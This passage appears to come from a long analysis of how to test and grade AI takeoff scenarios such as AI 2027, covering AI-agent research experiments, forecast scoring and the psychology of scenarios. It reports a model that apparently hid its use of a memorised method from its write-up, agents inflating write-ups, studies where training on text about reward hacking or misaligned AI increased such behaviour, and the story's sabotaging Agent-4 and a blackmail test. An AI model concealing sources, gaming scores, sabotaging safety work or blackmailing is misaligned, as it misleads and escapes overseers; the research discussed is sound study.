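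The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed good directions but abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults the researchers later found, the agents added caveats and continued. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software failed in nearly all the same ways, so the original software was probably not the main cause.

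The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this and released much of the material so that others can judge it. Two papers are also a small sample, as is Epoch AI's single invention. Still, the failures occur in similar places across the experiments, even though the tasks and scoring methods differ.

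Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers many more runs of a narrower task. The company had 18 models try to improve the training of a small language model, in 153 runs lasting up to eight days. The agents are ranked by a fixed measure, so each can keep trying changes and keep the ones that improve its result, whereas an agent working on an open question must also decide what would count as an answer.

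| Experiment | What it measures | Parameter it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Owen and Bye | Inventing and testing one new training method | Research taste, and the ability to carry out an idea |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Whole projects with open questions | Automation of engineering, and research taste |
| Prime Intellect | Improving a fixed score | Speed-up on tasks that a computer can grade |

Research taste is the most important parameter here, because the AI Futures Model uses it to determine how long the step from automated coding to automated research takes. The results suggest a low value for mid-2026 AI models. They don't provide a progress multiplier, and it would be meaningless to enter Sol's 15 per cent into the AI Futures Model as one.

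To get closer to a multiplier, an experimenter would need to know how often delegation saves time. Suppose a researcher needs ten weeks to do a project, or one week to check an AI's attempt at it. If one attempt in five succeeds, the researcher spends five weeks checking for each success, which doubles the pace. If one in twenty succeeds, checking takes twenty weeks, twice as long as doing the project unaided. The break-even point is one in ten. Inflated write-ups make checking slower, so they raise the success rate an AI needs for delegation to save time.

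METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic is compatible with this. AI can save engineers a great deal of time on code and well-defined improvements while people still choose the research questions. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a companion essay to the Kirgis paper, raises the objection that the slowest tasks would limit the overall speedup. Kokotajlo and Lifland answered that AI could choose better experiments. The agents in these two studies chose worse experiments than people did, so that answer depends on an ability these agents had not yet shown.

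It may appear soon. Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better on their task than models from a year earlier would have done, and more capable models came out while they were still writing. In November, METR summed up its latest tests in the title of a paper by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The paper adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Modellers should therefore date any parameter taken from a single experiment, and repeat the experiment before using an old value.

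It would also help to know how much of AI research each experiment covers. Epoch AI has divided the research at a leading AI company into more than 60 tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, but measurements could replace them one by one. The tasks would also need to be weighted by how much time they take. If AI fully automated 50 of 60 tasks but the other ten took up half of researchers' time, half the work would remain even though 83 per cent of the tasks were automated.

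### When the model already knows the story

Epoch AI's test worked only because the answer was not in the models' training data. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably had the SDPO paper in theirs, a problem known as contamination. Astra got the highest score with a method derived from part of SDPO. It searched the supplied code for the name SDPO but never mentioned it in its write-up. Owen and Bye concluded that Astra's score came mostly from memory.

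A model used to simulate a published takeoff scenario may repeat the plot from its training data. *AI 2027* has been online since April 2025, along with many summaries and arguments about it, so most models trained since then have probably learned the plot. If such a model plays a member of the OpenBrain committee and votes to keep using Agent-4, it may be weighing the arguments or continuing a familiar story. If it is continuing the story, its vote is no evidence that the plot is realistic.

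Experimenters can look for the effect of familiarity by disguising the story: renaming the companies, moving the crisis to another industry and changing details that shouldn't affect the decision. If a model keeps using Agent-4 in 80 per cent of runs of the original and 50 per cent of runs of the disguised version, familiarity could explain some or all of the 30-point difference, although the disguise might also have changed something that matters. Experimenters could also run the story on a model trained before April 2025, but it will be less capable, and its training data will still contain decades of fiction about rebellious machines.

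Such texts may also change how a model behaves outside any game. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on invented documents that discussed whether the company's model Claude cheats to get a good score, but contained no demonstrations of cheating. Models trained on documents claiming that Claude often cheats became more likely to cheat, though further training like that used for commercial models removed the most severe behaviour.

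In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea from the start of training. They trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and varied how much text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI was in each one's training data. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned actions from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

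These experiments show that stories about AI can influence AI, but not that *AI 2027* has done so. The researchers added large numbers of documents written for the purpose, whereas *AI 2027* and all its summaries are a tiny part of the text that a commercial model learns from.

How much contamination matters depends on the purpose of the exercise. A company testing whether its safeguards would stop a model from blackmailing an executive can use the result whatever caused the behaviour, because the model it sells was trained on the same stories. But *AI 2027* claims that OpenBrain's training causes Agent-4 to acquire its own goals. To test that claim, researchers would have to give the same training to a model whose earlier training data contained no stories about AIs resisting their developers.

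## Checking a scenario against what happened

By December 2026, the first twenty months of *AI 2027* had passed, so readers could compare them with events. But they can't score the story as a single forecast, because it describes one path without giving its probability, and they can't tell how much a different path would surprise its authors. One wrong detail is also a poor reason to call the whole story wrong. If a story makes twenty independent claims and each has an 80 per cent chance of coming true, all twenty will come true only about 1 per cent of the time.

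Graders can instead mark separate claims, score stated probabilities, or measure how fast events are moving compared with the story.

### Marking separate claims

In 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay that describes each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) lists 35 claims about the first three years and assesses each one.

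| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong | Score, with half marks for partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 83% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 70% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 56% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 67% |

(The totals here come from adding up the yearly rows. The evaluation's own totals are 8 partly right and 6 wrong, apparently an adding mistake.)

This is a good record for an essay written when few people had used a chatbot. Kokotajlo's estimate of about 5 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest training run of 2024 was close, but he wrongly expected many new chip factories to end the chip shortage. The evaluator thought the technical claims were more accurate than the social ones.

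The marks are rough. The evaluator spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. The essay's vague wording also left a lot to the evaluator's judgment. For example, in the essay, AI hype begins to fade in 2024. The evaluator counted this among the worst misses, but a reader thought it was completely right.

Including many easy claims also raises the score, so the evaluator rated each claim's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to base it on) and multiplied this by a mark of 0, 1 or 2. This corrects for easy claims but rewards wild guesses, because wrong claims lose no points. A difficulty 1 claim that is certain to be right earns 2 points, while a difficulty 5 claim with a 30 per cent chance of being right earns 3 on average.

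Giving half marks to partly correct forecasts can change how accurate a set of forecasts looks. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018. It scores 48 per cent if only fully correct forecasts count, and 57 per cent if partly correct ones get half marks. Kokotajlo's essay scores 54 and 67 per cent under the same two rules. These scores don't show that he is the better forecaster, because different people graded different claims.

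Selection is another reason for caution, since people still read Kokotajlo's 2021 essay partly because it turned out well. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the essay could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed, and that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after it appeared. Nobody has scored the forgotten scenarios that other people wrote in 2021, so nobody knows how many did badly.

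### Scoring probabilities

If a forecaster states probabilities, a grader can use the Brier score. For a forecast of probability p, the score is

(p − x)²

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. Someone who believes that an event has a 30 per cent chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 30 per cent, but 0.25 by saying either 10 or 50.

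The quantitative models published alongside and after *AI 2027* provide such probabilities. For example, the AI Futures Model put the chance of the 1.7-fold speed-up that METR's estimate for Anthropic later implied at less than 4 per cent. At 4 per cent, the Brier score is (0.04 − 1)² = 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1.

One such score doesn't prove that a model is bad. If a forecaster gives 25 events a 4 per cent chance each and one happens, the average score is an excellent 0.04. If one in four happens, the average is 0.23, hardly better than always forecasting 50 per cent.

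The outcome here is also uncertain. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress had been anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as in the past. A grader who is only 60 per cent sure that the event happened should expect a score of about 0.55 instead of 0.92.

*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) shows how to plan for scoring from the start. Its author chose five areas, including video and mathematics, and named two tasks in each, an easier one that AI had about an 80 per cent chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with a 20 per cent chance. If the probabilities are right, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the harder ones. But with only five easier tasks, AI would manage fewer than four of them about a quarter of the time, even if the probabilities were perfect and the tasks independent.

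Adding forecasting questions helps only if they are fairly independent. Coding scores, revenue and the value of AI companies all tend to rise when a good model comes out, so ten correct forecasts about them may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones. The most dramatic claims in *AI 2027*, such as the committee's vote, have no published probability.

### Measuring the pace

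The AI Futures Project prefers to ask how fast reality is moving compared with the story:

pace = months the progress took in the story / months it took in reality

If twelve months of predicted progress took eighteen, the pace is 12/18, or 0.67. In *AI 2027*, AI companies reach valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was worth that much in October, six months after publication, so the pace was about 0.33.

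AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that overall progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65 per cent of the pace the scenario predicted. This figure combines averages for several categories. The individual predictions give more flattering results, with a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. But seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule, and the team sensibly did not want one subject to dominate.

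The same result can look good or bad depending on how the grader measures it. The story predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. That was 88 per cent of the predicted score but only 19 per cent of the predicted improvement. METR's time horizons rose 1.04 times as fast as in a typical simulation with a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the team had originally published, which contained an error. A grader should use 1.04 to judge the underlying model and 0.66 to judge what readers saw in April 2025.

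The speed-up of AI research by AI looked worst, partly because the starting estimate was wrong. After the scenario was published, METR found that AI tools from early 2025 had slowed experienced programmers down. The AI Futures Project (2026) explained in a comment that its original estimate for early 2025 was therefore too high, which arguably makes the grade too harsh. For example, if a scenario has the speed-up rising from 1.3 to 1.5 in a year and it actually rises from 1.1 to 1.3, the increase is exactly as predicted. But the measured pace is zero, because the speed-up has only reached the scenario's starting value.

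In a July note added to their February assessment, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) wrote that the pace now looked more like 75 per cent. The full update by Lifland and colleagues in August gave 70 to 90 per cent, depending on the measures and how they were averaged. They had also dropped some older predictions, including those about test scores in mid-2025, so some of the improvement may come from leaving out the coding test. The new range isn't directly comparable with the old 65 per cent.

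The team's verdicts on some other claims from the two reviews were mixed.

| Claim in *AI 2027* | What the authors found |
|---|---|
| The leading company's annual revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| Rivals are 3–9 months behind the leader | 0–2 months between the top American companies |
| AI takes over much of coding in early 2026 | Very accurate |
| China is about six months behind in mid-2026 | Roughly right; one measure gives four months |
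| China's government brings its AI projects together in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| The leader is secure against criminal hackers and insiders | Not yet true of Anthropic or OpenAI |

The largest error was about how much attention the public pays to AI, judged by a survey measure the team had chosen. Lifland and colleagues wondered whether they should have picked a different measure, because AI seemed much more prominent to them than it had a year before. They may be right, but a forecaster who changes the measure after a miss can explain away almost any error.

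Vague claims were hard to check here too. *AI 2027* describes a late 2025 in which chatbots no longer cause incidents as extreme as the scandals of 2023 and 2024 unless users provoke them. In July 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had written and partly on its own. Lifland and Kokotajlo could not decide whether this counted against the claim.

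*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check from autumn 2025, is more favourable than the AI 2027 team's own review. It concludes that every prediction for August had essentially come true by the end of September, though it adds that these were the easiest predictions to verify. It puts the story only about a month ahead of reality, but that means four months of predicted progress took five months, a pace of 0.8. The team's own review is also harsher about the coding test, where the best score was still only 81 per cent at the end of the year.

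Any of these grades should be compared with what other people expected. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. Experts underestimated it less, and the overestimates came mostly from the heads of AI companies. *AI 2027* also overestimated the speed of progress on most measures, unlike most people.

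The errors also vary by subject. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project, analyses numerical forecasts from a survey at the start of 2025. The respondents overestimated the year's best SWE-bench score, predicting 88 per cent, but expected only about half the revenue that AI companies earned. Someone who checked only the coding forecasts would have concluded that the respondents were too optimistic.

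### The most likely year and the median

Much of the public argument about *AI 2027* concerns the year in its title. That was the year the team thought AGI was most likely to arrive (the mode), not their median, the date by which they thought it had a 50 per cent chance of arriving. The two differ when a long delay is more plausible than a very early arrival, as these invented probabilities show.

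| Year AGI arrives | Probability | Probability by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| Later or never | 45% | – |

In this forecast, the most likely year for AGI to arrive is 2027, the median is 2029, and the probability that it arrives by the end of 2027 is 30 per cent. If it doesn't arrive by then, the 30 per cent forecast has a good Brier score of 0.09.

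When the team published new forecasts at the end of 2025, the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the old most likely year with a new median. With the invented numbers, this comparison would look like a two-year delay even if nobody had changed their mind. The newspapers also attributed to Kokotajlo a date based on Lifland's parameters. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says the comparison is wrong but acknowledges that the team had not reported its old medians very prominently.

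The newspapers made a mistake, but the team deserves some of the blame, since most readers of a story called *AI 2027* will not look for the authors' medians in a footnote. The forecasts did move later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026. A journalist has to compare two medians for the same person and the same milestone to measure such changes.

Because the story's dates were not the team's central estimate, a pace below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that events moved more slowly than the team expected. The story reaches a superhuman coder 23 months after publication and superintelligence after 32. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was about a year later than the story's date. If that delay were spread evenly, he should have expected a pace of between 23/35 and 32/44, or about 0.66 to 0.73. The February grade of 65 per cent was therefore close to what he believed at publication.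 Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, which implies a pace of about 0.37, so events were moving faster than he had expected.

### What early success can't confirm

Most of the claims about 2025 and 2026 extend existing trends. People who expect a fast takeoff and people who don't both thought coding agents would improve and revenue would grow, so neither side has much reason to change its mind when those things happen.

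Suppose someone gives a fast takeoff a 30 per cent chance. If the scenario's early claims had a 60 per cent chance of coming true if a fast takeoff is coming, and a 50 per cent chance otherwise, then seeing them come true raises the estimate only to 34 per cent (0.18 / (0.18 + 0.35)). Good evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research would raise the estimate much more. If that evidence had a 50 per cent chance of appearing if a fast takeoff is coming, and a 10 per cent chance otherwise, it would raise the estimate from 30 to 68 per cent.

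METR's estimate matters more than dozens of correct details about 2025 because AI's contribution to research is the measure closest to the takeoff itself. In February, that contribution was behind the scenario. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that a speed-up of 1.7 was five months ahead of the scenario. That means 24 months of predicted progress took 19 months, about 1.26 times the predicted pace.

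Tadepalli doubts that AI deserves so much of the credit. Anthropic may have given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would make sense if AI made them more productive. Other evidence for a large effect includes informal polls in which staff reported working up to 12 times faster. OpenAI instead asked its researchers what they would give up to use the newest AI rather than an older model. The typical answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff, or 30 per cent of its computing power. Tadepalli calculates that this implies each researcher works only about 1.3 times faster, and overall progress is 1.10 to 1.12 times faster. He suspects the true effect is somewhat higher.

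The two companies may really differ, so the OpenAI survey doesn't refute METR's estimate. But OpenAI's question is probably better, because people are likely to think harder about what they would give up than about how many times faster they feel. If Tadepalli is roughly right, the surprising event that led to a Brier score of 0.92 did not happen.

Tadepalli also notes that Google DeepMind's latest public models have caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, although its published results on automating research look weaker than Anthropic's. In *AI 2027*, having AI systems that are better at research helps the leading company extend its lead. A rival catching up without that advantage is evidence against this link, unless Anthropic's unreleased models are still far ahead.

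Even a large speed-up today wouldn't confirm the rest of the takeoff. The story's multiplier rises from 4 to about 50 in six months, and nothing so far tests a rise like that. At a constant 65 per cent of the story's pace, superintelligence would come in mid-2029, after 49 months instead of 32. This calculation lengthens every step by the same factor, but if the feedback loop is weaker than in the story, the later steps could take much longer than the earlier ones, or never come.

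Predictions about intermediate steps would help with checking a scenario. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but asks for a more precise definition and for earlier signs that would show whether the prediction was on course. The AI Futures Project has named some signs for the end of 2026. If events follow the scenario, the leading company will have annual revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion, and AI will make software progress 1.9 times faster.

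The team's expectation for time horizons is less useful because its original and newer models differ by a factor of roughly seventeen. In a world on the *AI 2027* schedule, the time horizon would reach about three working weeks by the end of 2026 under the original model and about a year under the newer one. A result of three months could therefore count as far ahead or far behind, so the team needs to choose one model before it looks at the result.

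### Checking the economic story

Citrini Research presented "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" as a scenario and gave it no probability, so nobody can fairly score its figure of 10.2 per cent unemployment in June 2028. But researchers can check the mechanism behind it. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, turned a very similar story into a formal model and listed four conditions that would together largely disconfirm it by 2028:

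1. Wages in occupations exposed to AI grow at least as fast as the average.
2. New kinds of work that complement AI appear at least as fast as new work did in past waves of automation.
3. AI lowers prices by more than it lowers wages, so the typical household's real income rises.
4. Defaults and borrowing costs do not rise in the parts of the credit and mortgage markets exposed to AI.

Chen considers the crisis to be under way if the first and fourth conditions both fail. Each of the four conditions can hold or fail, which gives 16 combinations. Four of these confirm the story, one disconfirms it, and the other eleven do neither, so an undecided result is quite possible even in 2028.

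Chen expects a hiring freeze to be the first sign of trouble. It would be hard to notice at first, because jobs that companies never create don't appear in unemployment claims, which record only lost jobs.

Chen compared occupations and found no clear link between exposure to AI and employment growth from 2019 to 2023. The data end before coding agents became widely used in 2025, so they are weak evidence about a spiral that depends on those agents. They also measure jobs, whereas Chen's first condition is about wages.

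The first condition is also flawed, because it would have failed even without generative AI. Chen found that wages grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations between 2019 and 2023, but they had also done so between 2015 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. The slowdown after 2019 was larger, but with only 22 groups of occupations, chance could explain the difference. A better test would be whether the gap in wage growth has widened since ChatGPT's release.

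Chen warns that strong GDP growth does not count against the scenario, because output can rise while workers' incomes fall. That is correct, but healthy consumer spending would count against it, because the scenario's crisis begins with a lack of demand.

Productivity is another check, because output per hour should rise unusually fast if AI does the work of millions of people. A slow rise would suggest that companies have not yet replaced workers on that scale.

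Labour's share of income is harder to interpret. Chen notes that it has fallen by about 19 per cent since 1960, or roughly 0.3 per cent a year, and most of that fall came before generative AI. To attribute a decline to AI, economists would have to find that the share was falling faster than this long-run rate, and one record low would not be enough.

None of this settles Chen's four conditions. It is too early to say whether AI will hold down wages in exposed occupations, whether new work will replace the jobs AI takes over, or whether borrowers will default. Some of Chen's narrower predictions may be testable sooner. One of them fails if borrowers with excellent credit in technology centres fall behind on their mortgages no more often than borrowers elsewhere in the country.

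If all four conditions hold in 2028, investigators will still need to check how widely companies used AI. Chen's model predicts a crisis only if AI improves quickly and companies adopt it fast. If they adopted it slowly, the story's premise would be wrong, and the absence of a crisis would not test what follows from it.

### Deciding in advance what a miss would change

When a prediction fails, a forecaster can change a parameter, a mechanism or the whole model. Without a rule for choosing among these, the easiest option is nearly always to change a date and keep everything else.

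Lifland and colleagues describe Kokotajlo's method as writing a detailed path, waiting, checking whether events are roughly on track, and then speeding the story up or slowing it down. This works well for the valuation of AI companies, which rose as predicted but later. It doesn't work for China, where the government had not reacted as predicted by August 2026, even though Chinese AI was about as close to the American frontier as predicted. Moving the reaction to 2027 would keep the claim that such progress makes a government take over its AI industry, even though the failed prediction casts doubt on that claim.

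A count of hits can hide a failure of this kind. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from Aschenbrenner's essay: three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade away, which, according to the scorecard, matters a good deal for the essay's argument about geopolitics. It also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict.

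A team could write similar rules for a takeoff model. The thresholds below are only examples.

| Result by a fixed date | What to revise |
|---|---|
| The milestones arrive in the predicted order, at 50 to 90 per cent of the predicted pace | A parameter, such as the growth of computing power |
| AI does nearly all coding for a year, but the progress multiplier stays below 2 | A mechanism, the link between coding and research |
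| At least five of ten measures fall outside the model's 80 per cent ranges | The whole model |

The last rule allows for some bad luck. About two of ten results should fall outside a sound model's 80 per cent ranges, and if the results were independent, five or more would do so only about 3 per cent of the time. Since measures of AI progress tend to rise and fall together, five or more misses would be more common than that. The team should therefore choose measures that are as different as possible, and fix the list before the results arrive so that nobody can later drop the ones the model got wrong.

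## How a detailed story misleads its users

Most users of a takeoff scenario have to judge it before they can know whether it will come true. Well-chosen details predictably make a story seem more probable, even though each added detail can only make it less probable.

### Why details persuade

The probability that two events both happen can't exceed the probability of either one. If A is a Soviet invasion of Poland and B is a break in relations between Washington and Moscow, then P(A and B) ≤ P(B), because every future with both events is also a future with the break. People who judge the combination more probable commit the conjunction fallacy, which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described in 1983.

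In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

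The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, and a motive can have the same effect. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to rank, by likelihood, the possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman with a conviction for smuggling. When one of the findings was that he had killed an employee, 23 per cent of students ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the finding was that he had killed an employee to stop the employee talking to the police, 50 per cent did, although he could also have killed for revenge or in self-defence.

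*AI 2027* gives reasons for many of its events. Agent-4 sabotages safety research because it has its own goals, and the committee hesitates because China is two months behind. These reasons make the plot easier to believe, but sabotage for one particular reason is less probable than sabotage in general.

The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group of forecasters in Istanbul saw only one version, so the result can't be explained by their taking "suspension" to mean a suspension without an invasion. A better objection is that the second group learned something, because someone who had not thought of Poland could reasonably raise an estimate after being reminded of it. If so, the first group's mistake was a failure of imagination. Scenario writers can use the same defence, since a reader who had never considered that spies might steal an AI system has good reason to think a close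 race more likely after reading about it. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory. The students already knew that either man could win, so new information doesn't explain the difference. Asking students to explain the imagined result as well did not change the effect.

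Imagining an outcome doesn't change every estimate. In Carroll's second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record.

Someone who has played the American president in a four-hour takeoff wargame has probably imagined more than Carroll's students did. If organisers want to know how likely the players think a takeoff is, they should ask before and after the game, and distrust any increase that the players can't explain by something they learned.

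Asking for counts instead of percentages can also reduce the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five per cent of the students gave a higher figure for the second question. That share fell to 25 per cent when the questions asked for a number out of 100 men, and to 11 per cent when students also had to estimate first how many of the men were over 55. Reviewers of a takeoff scenario could similarly imagine 100 futures in which an American company builds a superhuman coder, then estimate in how many of them China has stolen an earlier system, and in how many of those the government takes over the company.

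### Ten steps at 80 per cent

People often judge an event's probability by how easily they can imagine a path to it. In *The Simulation Heuristic*, Kahneman and Tversky (1981) compare this to running a simulation in the mind. They suggest, from informal observation, that a story's plausibility depends much more on its weakest step than on the number of steps.

Users can misjudge which of two stories is more likely. Suppose one has ten independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance, and another has two independent steps, each with a 60 per cent chance. The first may seem more convincing because each of its steps is more likely, but its overall probability is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for the second.

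The 11 per cent depends on what the writer means by 80 per cent.

| Meaning of "80 per cent per step" | Probability of all ten steps |
|---|---|
| Each step has an 80% chance, whatever happens in the others | 11% |
| Each step has an 80% chance if all the earlier ones have happened | 11% |
| Each step has a 95% chance in a favourable world and 65% in an unfavourable one, and the two worlds are equally likely | 31% |
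| Either all the steps happen or none does | 80% |

In the third row, each step still has an 80 per cent chance on average. But if the first few steps happen, the world is probably favourable, so the later steps become more likely. Takeoff stories may work like this. If AI turns out to be good at choosing experiments, every later milestone becomes easier to reach. A critic who multiplies the separate probabilities of the milestones will then underestimate the story's probability. But if the writer has already taken the earlier steps into account, as in the second row, correlation is no reason to raise the 11 per cent.

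Kahneman and Tversky also expected people to favour an outcome with one plausible path over one that could happen in many unlikely ways. This makes plans look safer than they are. If a plan to control a powerful AI can fail in 50 independent ways, each with a 2 per cent chance, no single failure looks likely, but the chance of at least one is 64 per cent.

They also expected stories to favour dramatic turning points over slow change. This expectation and Lifland's worry that *AI 2027* has too few wild events can both be right, because readers may overestimate the chance of the theft they have read about while underestimating the combined chance of the surprises that nobody wrote down.

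In one of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, students read about a man who died when a truck hit his car, and completed the sentence "If only..." as his family might. Students changed the route in 33 answers when he had taken an unusual way home, but in only 8 when he had taken his normal one. Nobody wrote that he would have lived if he had reached the crossing two or three seconds earlier.

Readers of *AI 2027* who look for ways the story could have gone differently may think of the theft or the committee's vote. They are less likely to think of a slightly lower growth rate, even though the takeoff models show that changing such numbers can shift the result by years. Anyone reviewing a scenario should therefore ask what happens if each important number changes, as well as each event.

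### The fair comparison

A defender of *AI 2027* can reply that any future described in enough detail is improbable, including the one that will actually happen. A correct account of 2022 to 2026, written in 2021, would have looked absurdly specific. The low probability of a detailed story therefore doesn't count against a fast takeoff. The useful comparison is between classes of futures, such as those with a takeoff of less than two years and those with a slower one or none.

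Suppose there are ten detailed stories about a fast takeoff, each with a 2 per cent chance, and 80 about a slow takeoff or none, each with a 1 per cent chance. Each fast story is twice as likely as any of the others, but the fast stories have a combined chance of only 20 per cent, against 80 per cent for the rest. A writer who publishes the most likely story will describe a fast takeoff, and readers may conclude that a fast takeoff is the most likely outcome.

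Which futures to group together depends on the decision. A bank can group all those in which many well-paid borrowers lose their salaries within two years, whether or not China steals anything. A security team cares about all the futures with a theft, even if nobody loses a job.

### What scenario planners want from a story

Companies took up scenario planning largely because of its reputation at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, where Wack, its leading practitioner, denied that its purpose was prediction. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argued that forecasts work while the world stays much the same and fail when a company needs them most. He wanted scenarios to change managers' "microcosm", the mental model of the world on which they base their decisions.

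Shell's early scenarios combined obvious uncertainties, such as high or low economic growth, and managers didn't know what to do with them. Wack's team then studied what each oil-producing country wanted. Saudi Arabia, for example, would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground. In one group of scenarios from 1972, producers therefore limited supply and prices rose sharply by the end of 1975.

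A second group of scenarios described the conditions needed for business to continue as usual. One, nicknamed "three miracles", required large discoveries in every oil region, producers willing to use up their reserves, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff estimated about a 30 per cent chance of finding enough oil in each region. With four independent regions, the chance of finding enough in all of them would be 0.3⁴, or less than 1 per cent.

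Wack's team was applying the conjunction rule to a story that managers believed but had never written down. People who expect AI to improve smoothly, with no takeoff and no crisis, also have an unwritten story, and they should estimate the probability of its steps in the same way.

By Wack's own account, at most a third of Shell's important decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. In 1973 the team made the disruption its standard case, and the oil embargo began that October. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell's kind of scenario planning "has never really been about predicting the future".

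This is only partly convincing. By 1973 Wack's team was certain that oil prices would rise rapidly, and the scenarios became famous because prices did rise. A vivid scenario that was wrong could have changed managers' minds just as effectively. The team partly allowed for this with two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared for it.

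Long-range energy projections have usually been overconfident, and their critics argue that detailed storylines make the problem worse. As a storyline gains detail, it seems more probable, and readers find it harder to imagine other ways of reaching the same outcome. Writers seldom attach probabilities to their scenarios, so a set of them may cover too narrow a range without anyone noticing. The critics would start from what a particular decision requires. Most climate modellers, for instance, needed only the emissions from the storylines they were given and ignored the rest.

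### Do scenarios make people more or less confident?

Paul Schoemaker, an influential writer on scenario planning, tested how the method affects confidence ranges, the intervals within which people expect a value to fall. In work published in 1993, MBA students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins after using scenarios. People are usually too sure of their forecasts, and Schoemaker suggests that scenarios counteract this bias with another, the conjunction fallacy, which makes an unlikely alternative believable enough to shake their confidence.

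The opposite can also happen. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning* adds that when people had to give reasons for extreme outcomes, their ranges sometimes narrowed because they found the reasons hard to believe. In a 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek, psychology students who read scenarios became more confident in their forecasts than a control group. The results are hard to compare with Schoemaker's because his study had no control group and his students were more familiar with the subjects they were forecasting than Kuhn and Sniezek's were.

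Experiments with experts found no overall change in confidence. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports on workshops in which business executives, government planners and others assessed American transport projects. Each expert spent a morning on one of several scenarios, then heard in the afternoon how the projects had fared in the others. At a workshop run for a port, 69 per cent of judgements changed over the day, but average confidence went only from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent.

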